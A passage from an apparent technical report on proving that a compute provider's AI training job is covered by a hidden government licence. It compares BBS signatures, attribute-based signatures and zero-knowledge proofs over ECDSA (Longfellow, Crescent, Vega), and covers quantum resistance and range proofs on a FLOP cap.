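Here m is the field, s is a new random number that Larkfield picks for each presentation, and Y₀ and Y₁ are two more public points. This is Pedersen's commitment, which is also written with multiplication instead of addition. C reveals nothing about m, because for any other value of m there is some s that would give the same point.

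The operator needs to know that the number inside C is the one the agency signed. Larkfield therefore uses the same blind for the cap in its proof about the signature and its proof about C, and sends a single answer for both. If the two numbers differed, a single answer could pass both checks only with negligible probability.

For Larkfield's job, the licence and the presentation might look like this:

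| Position | Field | What the agency signs | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Agency and licence year | "AI training licence, 1 January to 31 December 2027" | Always visible |
| 1 | Holder | Hash of "Larkfield" | Hide |
| 2 | Cap | 500, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Commit |
| 3 | Permitted type of training | Hash of "Pre-training and fine-tuning of language models" | Show |
| 4 | Model plan | Hash of the plan | Hide |
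| 5–9 | Sites | Hashes of the three sites, then two fillers | Hide |
| 10 | Licence number | Hash of the number | Hide |
| 11 | Holder's secret | A random number that only Larkfield knows | Hide |

The operator receives the header, the permitted type, the point C and a proof, about 700 bytes in total. It learns that a holder of a 2027 licence for this type of training signed this job request, and that C contains that licence's cap. Larkfield can then attach a range proof that the number in C is at least 113, the most this job could consume in those units. The next operator would receive a different C for the same cap.

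With everything else hidden, the operator has not checked the site. Larkfield could show position 5, the northern data centre, in the same presentation. That would also reveal that this site comes first on Larkfield's list, so the agency should list the sites in an arbitrary order.

The agency has to sign the cap as a plain number, such as 500. BBS normally hashes each field, and hashes do not preserve size, so a range proof about a hashed cap would be meaningless. Looker and colleagues require that everyone know which positions hold plain numbers and which hold hashed text, for instance because the issuer publishes a list. A hash is itself a number, usually an enormous one, so an operator that mistook one for the cap might accept a job of almost any size.

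Position 11 holds a secret number that protects Larkfield if someone steals the agency's files. In basic BBS, anyone who has the signature and the fields can make presentations, and the agency holds copies of both. Blind BBS lets Larkfield choose the secret number, send the agency a commitment to it, and prove that it knows the committed number. The agency adds the commitment to B and signs the total without learning the number, so someone who later copies its files can't make presentations.

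A licensee could also lend its secret to an unlicensed developer, but hardware could make this harder. In *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS*, Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues (2026) propose that the agency's signature also cover the public key of a secure chip. The chip signs each challenge, and Larkfield's software then shifts both the key and the chip's signature by a random amount. The operator sees a valid signature from a key it will see only once. To lend the licence, Larkfield would then have to give the borrower use of the chip.

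Bernstein and colleagues present committed disclosure as a way to build proofs in modules. Until now, each new use of BBS has needed its own complete proof. In their design, the core proof exposes commitments, and separate modules prove things about them, such as a number's range or the possession of a device. Bormann (2026) defines a credential format along these lines, with each additional proof tied to the core by a Pedersen commitment. This would help AI licensing because nobody would have to design a licence-specific signature. A licensing body could reuse a module built for proving a citizen's age to prove claims about FLOP.

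### What a presentation still reveals

Looker and colleagues claim unlinkability even when operators cooperate with one another and with the issuer. The agency therefore cannot recognise Larkfield's presentation if an operator forwards it. The claim covers only the proof, not the other things the operator sees.

The header is one risk, since an individual expiry date there would link all of Larkfield's presentations. The header in the table is safe because every licence for 2027 shares it. Licences with individual dates would need those dates in hidden fields, along with further proofs about them.

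A verifier can also work out the number of fields, as with salted hashes, because the proof grows by 32 bytes for each hidden field. The fillers among the sites hide the real number. Shown fields must also use standard wording. If only one licence in the country permitted "pre-training of protein models", showing that field would identify the holder.

More subtly, a dishonest agency could sign each developer's licence with a different secret key, so that the public key used to verify a presentation would reveal which developer made it. Licensees can guard against this by comparing the public keys they receive with each other's or with a list that the agency publishes.

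### How hard a licence is to forge

The security of BBS depends on the hardness of a problem called *q-strong Diffie–Hellman* (q-SDH). An attacker receives the points P, x·P, x²·P and so on up to x^q·P, along with x·P₂, and must produce a number e of its choice and the point 1/(x + e)·P. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible on suitable curves. q corresponds roughly to the number of signatures the attacker has collected.

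A security proof shows that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve the hard problem. The guarantee is weaker when the forger's chance of success can be much higher than the chance of solving that problem. In Tessaro and Zhu's 2023 proof, a forger's chance of success could be up to q times the chance of solving q-SDH. The factor disappeared only in an idealised model in which attackers can only combine the points they have received.

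Tessaro illustrates the gap with a very large issuer that signs about 2^48 credentials on BLS12-381, the curve in the IRTF draft. For that issuer, the 2023 proof guarantees 80 bits of security (about 2^80 steps to break), compared with 104 bits in the idealised model. He adds that cryptographers had overlooked a 2011 proof for BBS+ that avoids this loss, so it was possible that the standards writers had switched to the weaker scheme.

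Rutchathon Chairattana-Apirom, Dennis Hofheinz and Tessaro largely settled the matter in 2026. They proved that a forger's chance of success is at most a constant multiple of the chance of solving the SDH problem with about ten times as many powers of x, however many signatures the issuer has made. The theorem covers issuers that sign each set of fields only once or always produce the same signature for it, which the hashed e in the IRTF draft ensures. They also showed that no proof of the usual kind can avoid the loss for issuers that pick e at random and may sign the same fields repeatedly. Tessaro now sees no clear reason to prefer BBS+.

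Attacks get easier as signatures accumulate. With q signatures on different sets of fields, a forger needs about √(r/q) point multiplications for suitable values of q. But a licensing body would sign few licences. With a thousand, this attack would still take about 2^122 steps, more than the roughly 2^117 that Looker and colleagues estimate for breaking the curve itself. Even the lossy 2023 proof guarantees about 117 bits of security at that scale. The 2026 theorem therefore makes little difference to an agency with a few dozen licensees, though it matters a great deal for a wallet with hundreds of millions of users.

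A bigger drawback for an international scheme is that the BBS signing key is awkward to divide. Governments that distrust one another might want several of them to sign each licence jointly, with none holding the whole key. But BBS signing involves dividing by x + e, so signatures made with shares of the key do not add up to a signature made with the whole key. Protocols for joint signing exist, but they need at least two rounds of messages between the signers. Pointcheval–Sanders signatures make joint signing easy, but their public key grows with the number of fields. A licence has perhaps a dozen fields, so the key would still be small.

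### What a quantum computer would change

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and calculate the agency's secret key x from its public key W. Anyone with such a computer could then issue licences in the agency's name, with any cap and any list of sites, and no operator could tell them from real ones. Larkfield cannot change the cap inside the commitment C because it does not know which multiple of Y₀ gives Y₁. A developer with such a computer could also calculate that multiple and open C as any cap it liked.

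Old presentations are much safer. Looker and colleagues state that the hidden fields and the signature stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power and the agency's secret key. The toy proof shows why, since any secret with a matching blind could have produced the same answer. An operator that stored Larkfield's presentation in 2027 and bought a quantum computer in 2045 would learn nothing new from the proof. The signature (A, e) itself doesn't have this protection, so Larkfield still has to guard its own files.

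An agency can therefore adopt BBS now without putting its licensees' present secrets at risk, as long as it moves to another scheme before anyone has such a machine. If licences last a year, it can replace them all in that time. Evidence is harder to protect. Once someone could calculate x, an operator could fabricate a presentation dated 2027 to excuse an unlicensed job it had run that year. To prevent this, operators would need to deposit a hash of each presentation with an independent party when they receive it.

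### Signing under a policy

BBS alone cannot prove that a licence permits one of several sites without revealing which. Hemanta Maji, Manoj Prabhakaran and Mike Rosulek designed a signature for such either-or rules in *Attribute-Based Signatures* (2011). The signature shows the operator that a single licensee whose attributes satisfy a stated policy signed a given message, without revealing who signed or which attributes they used.

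The scheme has four algorithms:

- **Setup** creates a public key and a master secret. Maji and colleagues divide this job between the issuing authority and a separate trustee.
- **AttrGen** takes the master secret and a licensee's list of attributes, and produces the licensee's signing key.
- **Sign** takes the signing key, a message and a policy that the licensee's attributes satisfy, and produces a signature.
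- **Verify** takes the public key, the message, the policy and the signature, and accepts or rejects.

An attribute is simply a label. The agency might define five cap tiers, starting at 10^25, 5×10^25, 1.2×10^26, 3×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and give each licensee a label for every tier that its cap reaches. Larkfield's cap of 5×10^26 earns it tiers 1 to 4. A licensee with a tier 3 label then has a cap of tier 3 or above, so Larkfield can sign its job request under this policy:

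pre-training AND cap tier 3 or above AND (site R OR site S)

The agency might license some developers for named buildings and others for whole regions, so let R be the northern data centre and S the region around it. The operator learns that the licence covers the northern centre, but not whether it names the building or the region. The OR would be a mistake if R and S were two separate buildings, because a developer licensed only for R would satisfy the policy and could then have its job run in S.

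Two licensees might try to combine their keys. Suppose that Fernhill holds a licence for site R with a tier 1 cap, and Oakmere holds a tier 4 licence for a site abroad. Between them they have every attribute in the policy, although neither licence covers the job. In the most efficient construction by Maji and colleagues, the agency picks a random point K for each licensee and builds it into every part of that licensee's key:

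key part for attribute u = 1/(a + b·u) · K

where a and b belong to the master secret. A signature combines the parts for the attributes it needs and also contains a disguised copy of K. Verification succeeds only if every part matches that K. Fernhill's part for the site contains one random point and Oakmere's part for the tier contains another, so a mixture fails, and neither company can convert its part without knowing a and b.

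This does not prevent lending. Oakmere could sign a request for a job that its own licence covers and let an unlicensed company run it. BBS also allows lending unless the agency ties the licence to hardware.

Maji and colleagues' definition of privacy requires that any two licensees who satisfy a policy produce a given signature with exactly the same probability. Even the agency therefore cannot tell their signatures apart, however much computing power it has. Old signatures would stay private against a quantum computer, as BBS presentations would. Such a computer could forge signatures, however, for the same reason as in BBS.

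Traceable variants let an auditor remove this anonymity. In the scheme of Escala, Herranz and Morillo (2011), a judge can identify the signer. *Decentralized Traceable Attribute-Based Signatures* (El Kaafarani, Ghadafi and Khader, 2014) allows several independent authorities to issue attributes and requires the tracing authority to prove that it has named the right signer. A licensing scheme could use several authorities if, say, one agency approved caps and another approved sites. In 2015, Ghadafi strengthened the definitions to better protect signers from being framed by dishonest authorities.

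In the usual design, the signer uses the auditor's public key to encrypt something that identifies the signer, and proves that it did so honestly. This weakens long-term privacy, because a quantum computer that could break the encryption would reveal who made every signature in an operator's archive. A BBS presentation with an encrypted name attached would have the same weakness.

### Choosing between the two

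Larkfield can also sign its request with BBS by putting the request's hash in the presentation header and revealing the permitted type and the site. Like an attribute-based signature, the result is a signature on the request by an unnamed licensee, and nobody can link it to the licensee's other signatures. Licensees cannot pool fields under BBS either, because one signature covers the whole list. The difference in size hardly matters. On the same curve, an attribute-based signature under Larkfield's policy would take nine points, or a little under 600 bytes, compared with about 700 bytes for the BBS presentation.

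BBS handles the cap better. With a committed cap, Larkfield can prove that the licence covers whatever figure the job requires, whereas attribute-based signatures require the agency to fix tiers in advance, as it does with the yes/no flags. BBS also has the stronger security argument, since the most efficient attribute-based construction is proven secure only against attackers who treat the curve as a black box. Maji and colleagues offer other constructions with stronger proofs, but their signatures are longer.

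Attribute-based signatures are better when a rule contains alternatives, such as "site R or site S". BBS needs an additional proof that the hidden field belongs to a given set. Committed disclosure makes such proofs easier to attach, which reduces the advantage of a special signature. With an attribute-based signature, Larkfield signs the policy together with the request, so an auditor reading the signature years later can see which rule the licence satisfied.

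BBS looks like a better fit than attribute-based signatures for a licence like Larkfield's, because the licence depends mostly on one number. The case for attribute-based signatures would be stronger if a law let developers qualify by several routes, such as a full licence, a university exemption or an approval from an allied country, and a developer had reason to hide which one it used.

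## Zero-knowledge proofs over ordinary signatures

BBS would require the agency to sign licences in a way that few organisations have used. The agency could instead change nothing and keep signing with ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), the standard signature in many web certificates and digital driving licences. Larkfield would keep the licence to itself and send the operator a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a signed licence meeting the operator's conditions.

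Governments had already begun issuing credentials as SD-JWTs and mdocs when researchers at Google and Microsoft set out to add this kind of privacy to them. Google built Longfellow, and Microsoft built Crescent and Vega. The designers tested these systems mostly on mobile driving licences, with a holder proving they are above a certain age. Nobody appears to have applied any of the systems to an AI licence.

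### Turning the licence check into a circuit

A general-purpose proof system works on a *circuit*, a fixed list of additions and multiplications, usually modulo a large prime. *Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026), a draft internet specification, defines the task as proving that for a public input x and a circuit C there is a hidden w with C(x, w) = 0. For Larkfield, x contains the agency's public key, the operator's random number and the details of the job. The hidden w contains the licence, its salts, the agency's signature and Larkfield's own signature on the job request.

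Any check a computer can do can become a circuit. The equation b·(b − 1) = 0, for example, holds only if b is 0 or 1, and a + b − 2ab gives the exclusive-or of two such bits. For a licence in one of the salted-hash formats, the circuit has to

1. hash the signed document and check the agency's signature on the result;
2. find Larkfield's public key in the document and check Larkfield's signature on the operator's random number and the job request;
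3. find the dates and check that they span the job;
4. hash the row that contains the cap and check that the result is in the signed list;
5. read the cap from that row and compare it with the most the job could use.

The operator learns that all five checks succeeded, but it never sees the agency's signature, the list of hashes or Larkfield's public key, so two operators have no values to match. Larkfield can also prove a fact about its cap without showing the cap. These two properties remove the two main weaknesses of salted hashes.

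The signature check is fairly cheap. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). Given the document's hash z, the agency's public key Q and a fixed public point G, the circuit calculates

R = (1/s) · (z·G + r·Q)

and checks that the first coordinate of R equals r, modulo the number of points on the curve. Kaviani and Setty (2026), in *Vega*, do this with about 10,000 equations. To keep the number so low, the circuit must calculate modulo the same prime as the curve. A circuit that uses another prime has to imitate the curve's arithmetic, which Kaviani and Setty put at up to a thousand times the cost.

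### Why the document costs more than the signature

Google's *Benchmarks*, last updated in October 2025, gives times for Longfellow on an Apple M4 using one processor thread. Proving possession of one ECDSA signature takes 16.7 milliseconds. Proving that a hidden document of up to 2,048 bytes has a given SHA-256 hash takes 125 milliseconds, more than seven times as long. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which arithmetic modulo a large prime is poorly suited to, and it repeats the procedure for every 64 bytes.

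The circuit must also hide the document's length, which could reveal how many sites a licence lists, so every licence goes through a circuit of the same size. Padding a short licence with zeros would change its hash, and the agency's signature would no longer match. Kaviani and Setty instead compute the running hash after every 64-byte block, up to a fixed maximum, and let the prover secretly select the block where its document ends. If the prover selects the wrong block, the result is a hash that the agency never signed.

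The circuit also has to find the licence's fields, because the agency signs a string of bytes and the signature doesn't mark which bytes hold the cap. Longfellow's circuit includes a parser that works through the document's structure. Frigo and shelat found that the document format accounted for the largest part of their proving time.

Kaviani and Setty avoid the full parser by having the prover supply the positions of the bytes it wants to use. The circuit then checks that those bytes are in the document, follow the right field name and are adjacent. Suppose the cap in Larkfield's licence is written as 500, in units of 10^24 FLOP, and the salt in the same row begins with a 9. Without the adjacency check, Larkfield could take 5, 0 and 0 from the cap and the 9 from the salt, and prove that its cap was 5,009.

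This shortcut assumes that the issuer's documents are well formed and that each field name appears only once. A driving licence easily meets these conditions, but an AI licence might not, because the developer writes its own model plan. If the agency copied the plan into the signed text, Larkfield could include a sentence in the plan that imitates the cap field and point the circuit to it. The salted-hash formats prevent this because the signed document contains only the plan's hash.

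### Longfellow

Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat at Google designed Longfellow and described it in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024). Longfellow combines two older methods, sumcheck and Ligero.

*Sumcheck* lets someone check a large sum without adding it up. Suppose Larkfield claims that the four values of g(a, b) = 3a + 2ab + b, with a and b each 0 or 1, add up to 10. Larkfield sends the operator the formula g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 8X + 1. The operator checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 (1 + 9), then picks a random number, say 5, where the formula gives 41. Larkfield now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 41, so it sends g(5, X) = 11X + 15. The operator checks that 15 + 26 = 41, picks another random number, 7, and works out for itself that g(5, 7) = 92, which matches 11 × 7 + 15.

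If Larkfield had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to start from a false formula such as 9X + 1. This formula agrees with the true one only at X = 0, so a random choice of X would almost always expose the false claim. The method saves nothing with four values, but with a million the operator needs only twenty rounds.

Longfellow arranges its circuit in layers and writes the values in each layer as sums over the previous layer. Sumcheck reduces the claim that the final outputs are zero to a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this step until it reaches a claim about the inputs, which are the licence and its signatures.

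Larkfield's formulas would leak information about the licence, so Larkfield masks every message it sends by adding a random number. It commits to these random numbers and to the licence beforehand. The operator cannot check the masked messages directly, so Larkfield uses Ligero to prove that they would pass every check if the masks were removed.

*Ligero* needs only a hash function. Larkfield writes its secret numbers in the rows of a table, treats each row as points on a curve, and extends the row with many more points on the same curve. It hashes the columns and sends the operator a single value that fixes them all. The operator then asks for random combinations of the rows and for some randomly chosen columns. A false table would conflict with the combinations in so many columns that the sample would almost certainly include one. The opened columns do not reveal the secrets because Larkfield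 adds random padding to each row.

Longfellow opens 140 of several thousand columns, which gives 115 bits of security according to *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025). As with BBS, a hash replaces the operator's random choices, so the whole proof fits in one message.

Ligero alone could prove the whole circuit, but Larkfield would then have to commit to every intermediate value. Mohnblatt reports in *Highlights of libZK, the Google Wallet ZKP* that adding sumcheck made the prover about twenty times faster.

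Longfellow also splits the work between two circuits. One uses the prime of the ECDSA curve. The other handles hashing and parsing in a number system where exclusive-or is ordinary addition and takes almost no computation. Larkfield must show that both circuits use the same licence, so each circuit calculates a short checksum of the data they share, using a key made from one random number chosen by Larkfield and another chosen by the operator. Larkfield must commit to its data before it learns the operator's number, or it could find two different licences with the same checksum. Kaviani and Setty object that this link is custom-built and works only for a designated verifier. If the operator's number were replaced with one derived from a hash of Larkfield's commitment, an auditor could recheck the proof years later, because nobody would have chosen that number.

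In the 2024 tests, a full mdoc proof took 1.17 seconds to make and 0.68 seconds to check on a Pixel 6 Pro, a 2021 phone. The proof covered the issuer's signature, the holder's signature, a revocation check and the holder's age, and was about 300 kB long. a16z crypto's *Privacy-preserving digital identity*, an undated summary of a talk by shelat, gives a time of under 700 milliseconds on an unnamed mobile device.

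*libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a standards meeting in March, reports a further gain of more than 20 per cent from faster encoding and sumcheck. But its time for one ECDSA signature is the same 16.7 milliseconds that Google published in October 2025. The 2024 paper gave 60 milliseconds, but its summary does not name the device, so the two figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the software.

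### Crescent and its trusted setup

Christian Paquin, Guru-Vamsi Policharla and Greg Zaverucha published Crescent at the end of 2024. Larkfield would do the slow work once, when it received the licence, by making a proof that the agency's signature is valid. For this, Crescent uses Groth16, a 2016 proof system whose proofs consist of just three curve points, A, B and C, however large the circuit is. The operator checks an equation of the form

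pair(A, B) = V · pair(C, Δ),

where Δ is a public point and V depends on the public inputs.

If Larkfield sent the same three points to every operator, they could link its presentations. For each one it therefore picks two random numbers, t and u, and sends

A′ = (1/t)·A

B′ = t·B + t·u·Δ

C′ = C + u·A

Both sides of the equation gain the same factor, pair(A, Δ) raised to the power u, so the new proof is still valid, but it looks unrelated to the old one. Larkfield also sends a fresh commitment to each field it wants to prove something about, such as the cap, and a separate proof that it holds the secret key belonging to the licence.

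On an Intel Xeon W-2133 workstation, the slow step took 20 seconds and 593 MB for an SD-JWT, and 140 seconds and 1.1 GB for an mdoc, even without the proof about the holder's key. A file called the prover's key takes up most of that space.

The prover's key comes from a *trusted setup*, in which somebody calculates the key from secret random numbers and then deletes the numbers. Anyone who kept them could prove false statements, such as that they held a licence with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and no operator could detect it. To reduce this risk, organisers usually have many people each contribute a secret. The setup is then safe if at least one of them deletes their secret.

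Such a ceremony would suit AI licensing better than a consumer app, because only a few governments, operators and developers would use the system. All of them could take part, so each would have to trust only itself. But Groth16 needs a separate setup for every circuit, and Kaviani and Setty point out that a longer credential, a new condition or a bug fix would each mean repeating the ceremony. The terms of AI licences would probably change often in the first few years, and a regulator that had to reassemble a dozen governments to fix an error might be slow to do it.

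### Vega and the objection to it

Kaviani and Setty designed Vega to keep Crescent's reusable work without the trusted setup. Larkfield would commit once to the parts that never change, such as the licence and the agency's signature, and disguise those commitments differently for each operator. Vega also reduces the work of proving the hash by *folding*. Hashing a 2,048-byte document repeats the same calculation 32 times, so the prover merges the 32 sets of values into one random combination and proves only that the combination is correct.

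The three systems were compared in May 2026 on a Microsoft Azure server with 16 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory. Each system had to prove the age of a driving licence holder, with 1,920 bytes of signed data.

| System | Threads | Setup | Once per credential | Each proof | Checking | Proof size | Prover's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 16 | 106 s | 25.7 s | 182 ms | 89 ms | 16 kB | 711 MB |
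| Longfellow | 1 | 5.6 s | None | 501 ms | 244 ms | 325 kB | 0.2 MB |
| Vega | 1 | 0.21 s | 390 ms | 237 ms | 57 ms | 108 kB | 0.46 MB |
| Vega | 16 | 0.05 s | 65 ms | 92 ms | 23 ms | 108 kB | 0.46 MB |

Kaviani and Setty's claim that Vega proves 5.4 times faster than Longfellow compares Vega on sixteen threads with Longfellow on one. When both use one thread, Vega is about twice as fast, and it loses this advantage when the holder uses a credential only once, because it then needs 390 + 237 = 627 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Vega*, a blog post from the same month, attributes the 92 milliseconds to a "commodity client device", although Kaviani and Setty measured it on the Azure server. The software is changing quickly. The first version, which Kaviani and Setty (2025) released in November, took 212 milliseconds to prove and 51 to check.

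Frigo and colleagues raise two objections to Vega. The first is that folding requires commitments that can be added together, like Pedersen's, and the ones Vega uses would fail against a quantum computer. The second is that Vega's security proof lacks the usual efficient *extractor*, a procedure that recovers the hidden licence from any program able to produce convincing proofs. An extractor shows that nobody can produce such proofs without a licence. Without an efficient one, the guarantee is weaker, but Frigo and colleagues do not describe an attack. This objection takes up one slide, and they are promoting a rival system.

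The quantum objection matters more for a body that licenses AI training. Vega and Crescent rely on the discrete logarithm problem, so a quantum computer could produce false proofs in either system. Longfellow relies only on SHA-256, for which no such attack is known.

### Signatures that survive a quantum computer

Longfellow's quantum resistance does not help much if the agency signs licences with ECDSA, because a quantum computer could forge an ECDSA signature just as it could forge a BBS one. The forger could then use Longfellow to make a valid proof about the false licence. To prevent this, the agency would also have to switch to a quantum-resistant signature.

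The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2024. Frigo and colleagues report that Longfellow can prove possession of a signature in ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, in 858 milliseconds on an Apple M4. That is about fifty times as long as for ECDSA. The figure excludes hashing and parsing the document. A real licence check would need a second signature, from Larkfield, so the whole proof might take two or three seconds on a laptop.

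Such a delay would annoy someone proving their age on an old phone, but not a company about to start an 80-day training run. A licence could therefore have both a post-quantum signature and hidden fields, a combination BBS cannot offer.

This matters more the longer a licence must remain credible. One-year licences leave time to switch, as with BBS. If the agency licensed a data centre or a developer for fifteen years, a forger could exploit any weakness that appeared in that time. Stored evidence benefits most, because a court could trust Larkfield's 2027 proof decades later without a record deposited with a third party. This would require that the agency signed with ML-DSA, that the proof relies only on hashes, and that nobody had broken ML-DSA or SHA-256 by then.

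Like BBS presentations, old Longfellow proofs would continue to hide the licence. Cascudo and colleagues explain that even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell which of the licences that satisfy the conditions was used to make a proof.

In a July 2026 talk, also titled *libZK*, Frigo, shelat and colleagues went further and called new deployments of elliptic-curve cryptography "not responsible". That standard would rule out BBS, Crescent and Vega. It seems too strict for one-year licences whose hidden fields stay hidden anyway, but a licensing body that expects to keep one system for decades should probably follow it.

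### What an AI licence would need

Much of the engineering in these systems is meant for people who prove things on their phones many times a day. Larkfield has servers and might show its licence thirty times a year, so it could accept Crescent's 140 seconds of preparation. A 325 kB proof would also be easy for it to send.

The usual case against BBS is also weaker for AI licences. Frigo and colleagues say that identity schemes cannot use BBS because those schemes must work with existing credentials and the security chips in people's phones. There are no existing AI licences, and a developer can buy whatever hardware the law requires. An agency might still prefer ordinary signatures because its staff and suppliers know how to protect the keys, and because Larkfield could reveal fields in the usual way if the proof software failed.

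The harder task is to write a circuit for the licence's terms and check that it is correct. Kaviani and Setty wrote about 4,900 lines of code for Vega's circuits, in addition to 8,500 for the proving system. Mohnblatt says that a circuit takes forever to prove if it has too many constraints and has a soundness bug if it has too few. The spliced cap of 5,009 is a soundness bug. An operator could not spot it, because a proof that exploits the bug looks like any other and the licence behind it is hidden.

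Since speed hardly matters, the agency can choose tools that make the circuit easier to read. *Proof-of-Concept for ZKPs*, a January 2026 comparison for electronic identity, covers Longfellow, a BBS-based system and circuits written in Noir, a programming language for zero-knowledge proofs. The team was surprised to find the Noir version the easiest to write. It took 1.5 seconds to combine four checks (the holder's device, the issuer's signature, conditions on the fields, and revocation) and produced a 16 kB proof, compared with roughly 1.2 seconds and under 1 MB for Longfellow. The Noir test ran on a MacBook Pro rather than a phone, and its proofs would not withstand a quantum computer.

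The agency could also simplify the licence by defining a format in which every field occupies 32 bytes at a fixed position, with hashes in place of longer texts such as the model plan. Larkfield's cap, dates, permitted type, sites, licence number and public key would fit into fifteen such fields, or 480 bytes. The circuit would not need a parser or a way to hide the length, and free text could no longer be mistaken for a field. Hashing 480 bytes takes eight blocks, which Longfellow proves in about 35 milliseconds on an M4. The remaining work would be mostly signature checks and hashing, for which circuits already exist, plus a few comparisons specific to AI.

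Standard wallet software could not read such a licence, but that seems a small loss for a scheme with a few dozen licence holders. The agency would have to publish the circuit and give each version its own identifying hash, so operators in different countries could confirm that they were checking the same conditions.

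## Proving that the hidden licence covers this job

Larkfield can hide its licence with BBS or with a proof over an ordinary signature, but the operator has to compare the same things either way. A licence covers a job if

1. the most compute the job could use is no more than the cap;
2. the licence permits the declared type of training;
3. the licence permits the declared site;
4. the licence is valid from the job's first day to its last.

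For compute and dates, the operator needs to know that one number is at least as large as another. For type and site, it needs to know whether a value is on a list, a check called set membership. The model plan is free text, and no program can decide whether a training run fits a paragraph about "a general-purpose assistant with safeguards against misuse in biology". If part of the plan should limit the job, the agency has to turn that part into a number or a yes/no field when it issues the licence. It might add a maximum number of model parameters, or a field stating whether the training data may include genetic sequences. Larkfield would then declare the matching facts in its job request.

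| Check | Job request | Licence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,122 units of 10^23 FLOP | Cap of 5,000 units | Range proof |
| Type of training | Pre-training of a language model | One yes/no field for each type | Show one field |
| Site | Northern data centre | Three sites in five places | Either-or proof |
| Dates | 1 March to 19 May 2027 | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Two range proofs, or a shared licence year |
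| Model plan | Nothing | Hash of the text | None, unless the agency encodes it |

### Turning the job into a number

The operator calculates the maximum compute from the job request. An H100 performs at most about 9.9×10^14 operations a second in 16-bit formats, so the job could use

16,384 chips × 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second × 6,912,000 seconds ≈ 1.121×10^26 FLOP.

Rounding the speed up to 10^15 gives a slightly higher total, 1.13×10^26 FLOP. The agency should publish the speed to assume for each chip, or two operators could calculate different totals for the same job. It must also specify which number format to use. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit formats, which would put this job at 2.2×10^26 FLOP.

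A check against peak speed can reject jobs that would stay under the cap. A developer with a cap of 10^26 FLOP could not book this job, although chips working at 40 per cent of peak would use only 4.5×10^25 FLOP. The agency can allow for this by defining caps in terms of peak compute, so developers apply for a cap that fits the hardware they plan to rent.

The unit used for the cap matters too. The agency could write the cap in single FLOP, as a 5 followed by 26 zeros, and BBS could sign it, since a field can hold numbers up to about 5×10^76. The obstacle is the range proof. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) describes a modular credential format. It is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, has not endorsed. The June 2026 version limited a range to a width of 2^64, or about 1.8×10^19, unless a particular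 scheme allowed more. That is plenty for dates but far too little for FLOP. Common software also loses digits when it reads whole numbers above about 9×10^15 from JSON, the text format that the draft uses.

A coarser unit avoids both problems. In units of 10^23 FLOP, Larkfield's cap is 5,000 and the job comes to 1,121.1. The operator rounds the job up to 1,122, because the proof handles only whole numbers and rounding down would let a job slightly exceed a cap. One unit is less than two hours of training on this job. Units of 10^24 would also fit, but rounding up could then lose a developer up to 17 hours of training.

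### Proving that the cap is large enough

Larkfield's presentation contains the commitment C = s·Y₀ + 5,000·Y₁, and the BBS proof shows the operator that C holds the cap the agency signed. Larkfield still has to show that this cap is at least 1,122 and less than an upper bound, here 100,000, which stands for 10^28 FLOP.

Bormann's June version borrowed its method from the IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft by Cathie Yun, Christopher Wood and Armando Faz-Hernandez about credentials that an anonymous user can show only a fixed number of times. The method works on the difference between the cap and the request, 5,000 − 1,122 = 3,878. If the difference lies between 0 and 98,877, the cap is in the range. Larkfield writes the difference as a sum of numbers from a fixed list, using each at most once:

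3,878 = 2,048 + 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 32 + 4 + 2.

The list contains the sixteen powers of two from 1 to 32,768, and the number 33,342. The powers of two add up to 65,535, and 33,342 brings the total to 98,877, the end of the range, so no selection can go past it. Larkfield makes a yes/no choice, or bit, for each of the seventeen numbers. Seven of its bits are 1 and ten are 0.

Larkfield and the operator then go through three steps:

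1. Larkfield commits to each bit b separately, as D = t·Y₀ + b·Y₁, with a new random number t for each.
2. Larkfield proves that every b is 0 or 1.
3. The operator multiplies each D by its number from the list, adds the results, and checks that the total equals C − 1,122·Y₁.

The third step works because Pedersen commitments can be added together. Larkfield picks the last t so that the random parts add up to s.

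For the second step, Larkfield proves that it knows a number t′ for which

D = b·D + t′·Y₀.

If b is 1, the two D's cancel and t′ is 0. If b is 0, t′ is the same as t. If b were 2, Larkfield would need a t′ for which t′·Y₀ = −t·Y₀ − 2·Y₁. It could find one only if it knew which multiple of Y₀ gives Y₁, and finding that multiple is the discrete logarithm problem again.

Without this step, cheating would be easy. Suppose the licensee Fernhill has a cap of 3×10^25 FLOP, or 300 units, which is 822 units less than this job needs. Fernhill could commit to −822 as the "bit" for the number 1 and to 0 for all the others, and the total in the third step would be correct. Requiring every bit to be 0 or 1 prevents this, because no selection of the numbers adds up to −822.

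Each bit takes one commitment and three answers, which comes to 144 bytes on the curve BBS uses, so Larkfield's seventeen bits take about 2.4 kB. If the agency had written the cap in single FLOP, the proof would need 93 bits and about 13 kB, which is still small. *ARC Cryptography* also requires the software to choose the bits in the same amount of time whatever the secret number is, since a measurable difference in timing could reveal something about the cap.

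The July version of Bormann's draft dropped this construction and its 2^64 limit, and leaves the choice of method open. The construction came from a specification by Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), which the IETF now lists as expired and as a "Dead WG Document", without giving a reason. The mathematics does not depend on that document. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025), a more general specification, includes range proofs among its examples.

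### Why every licensee needs the same upper bound

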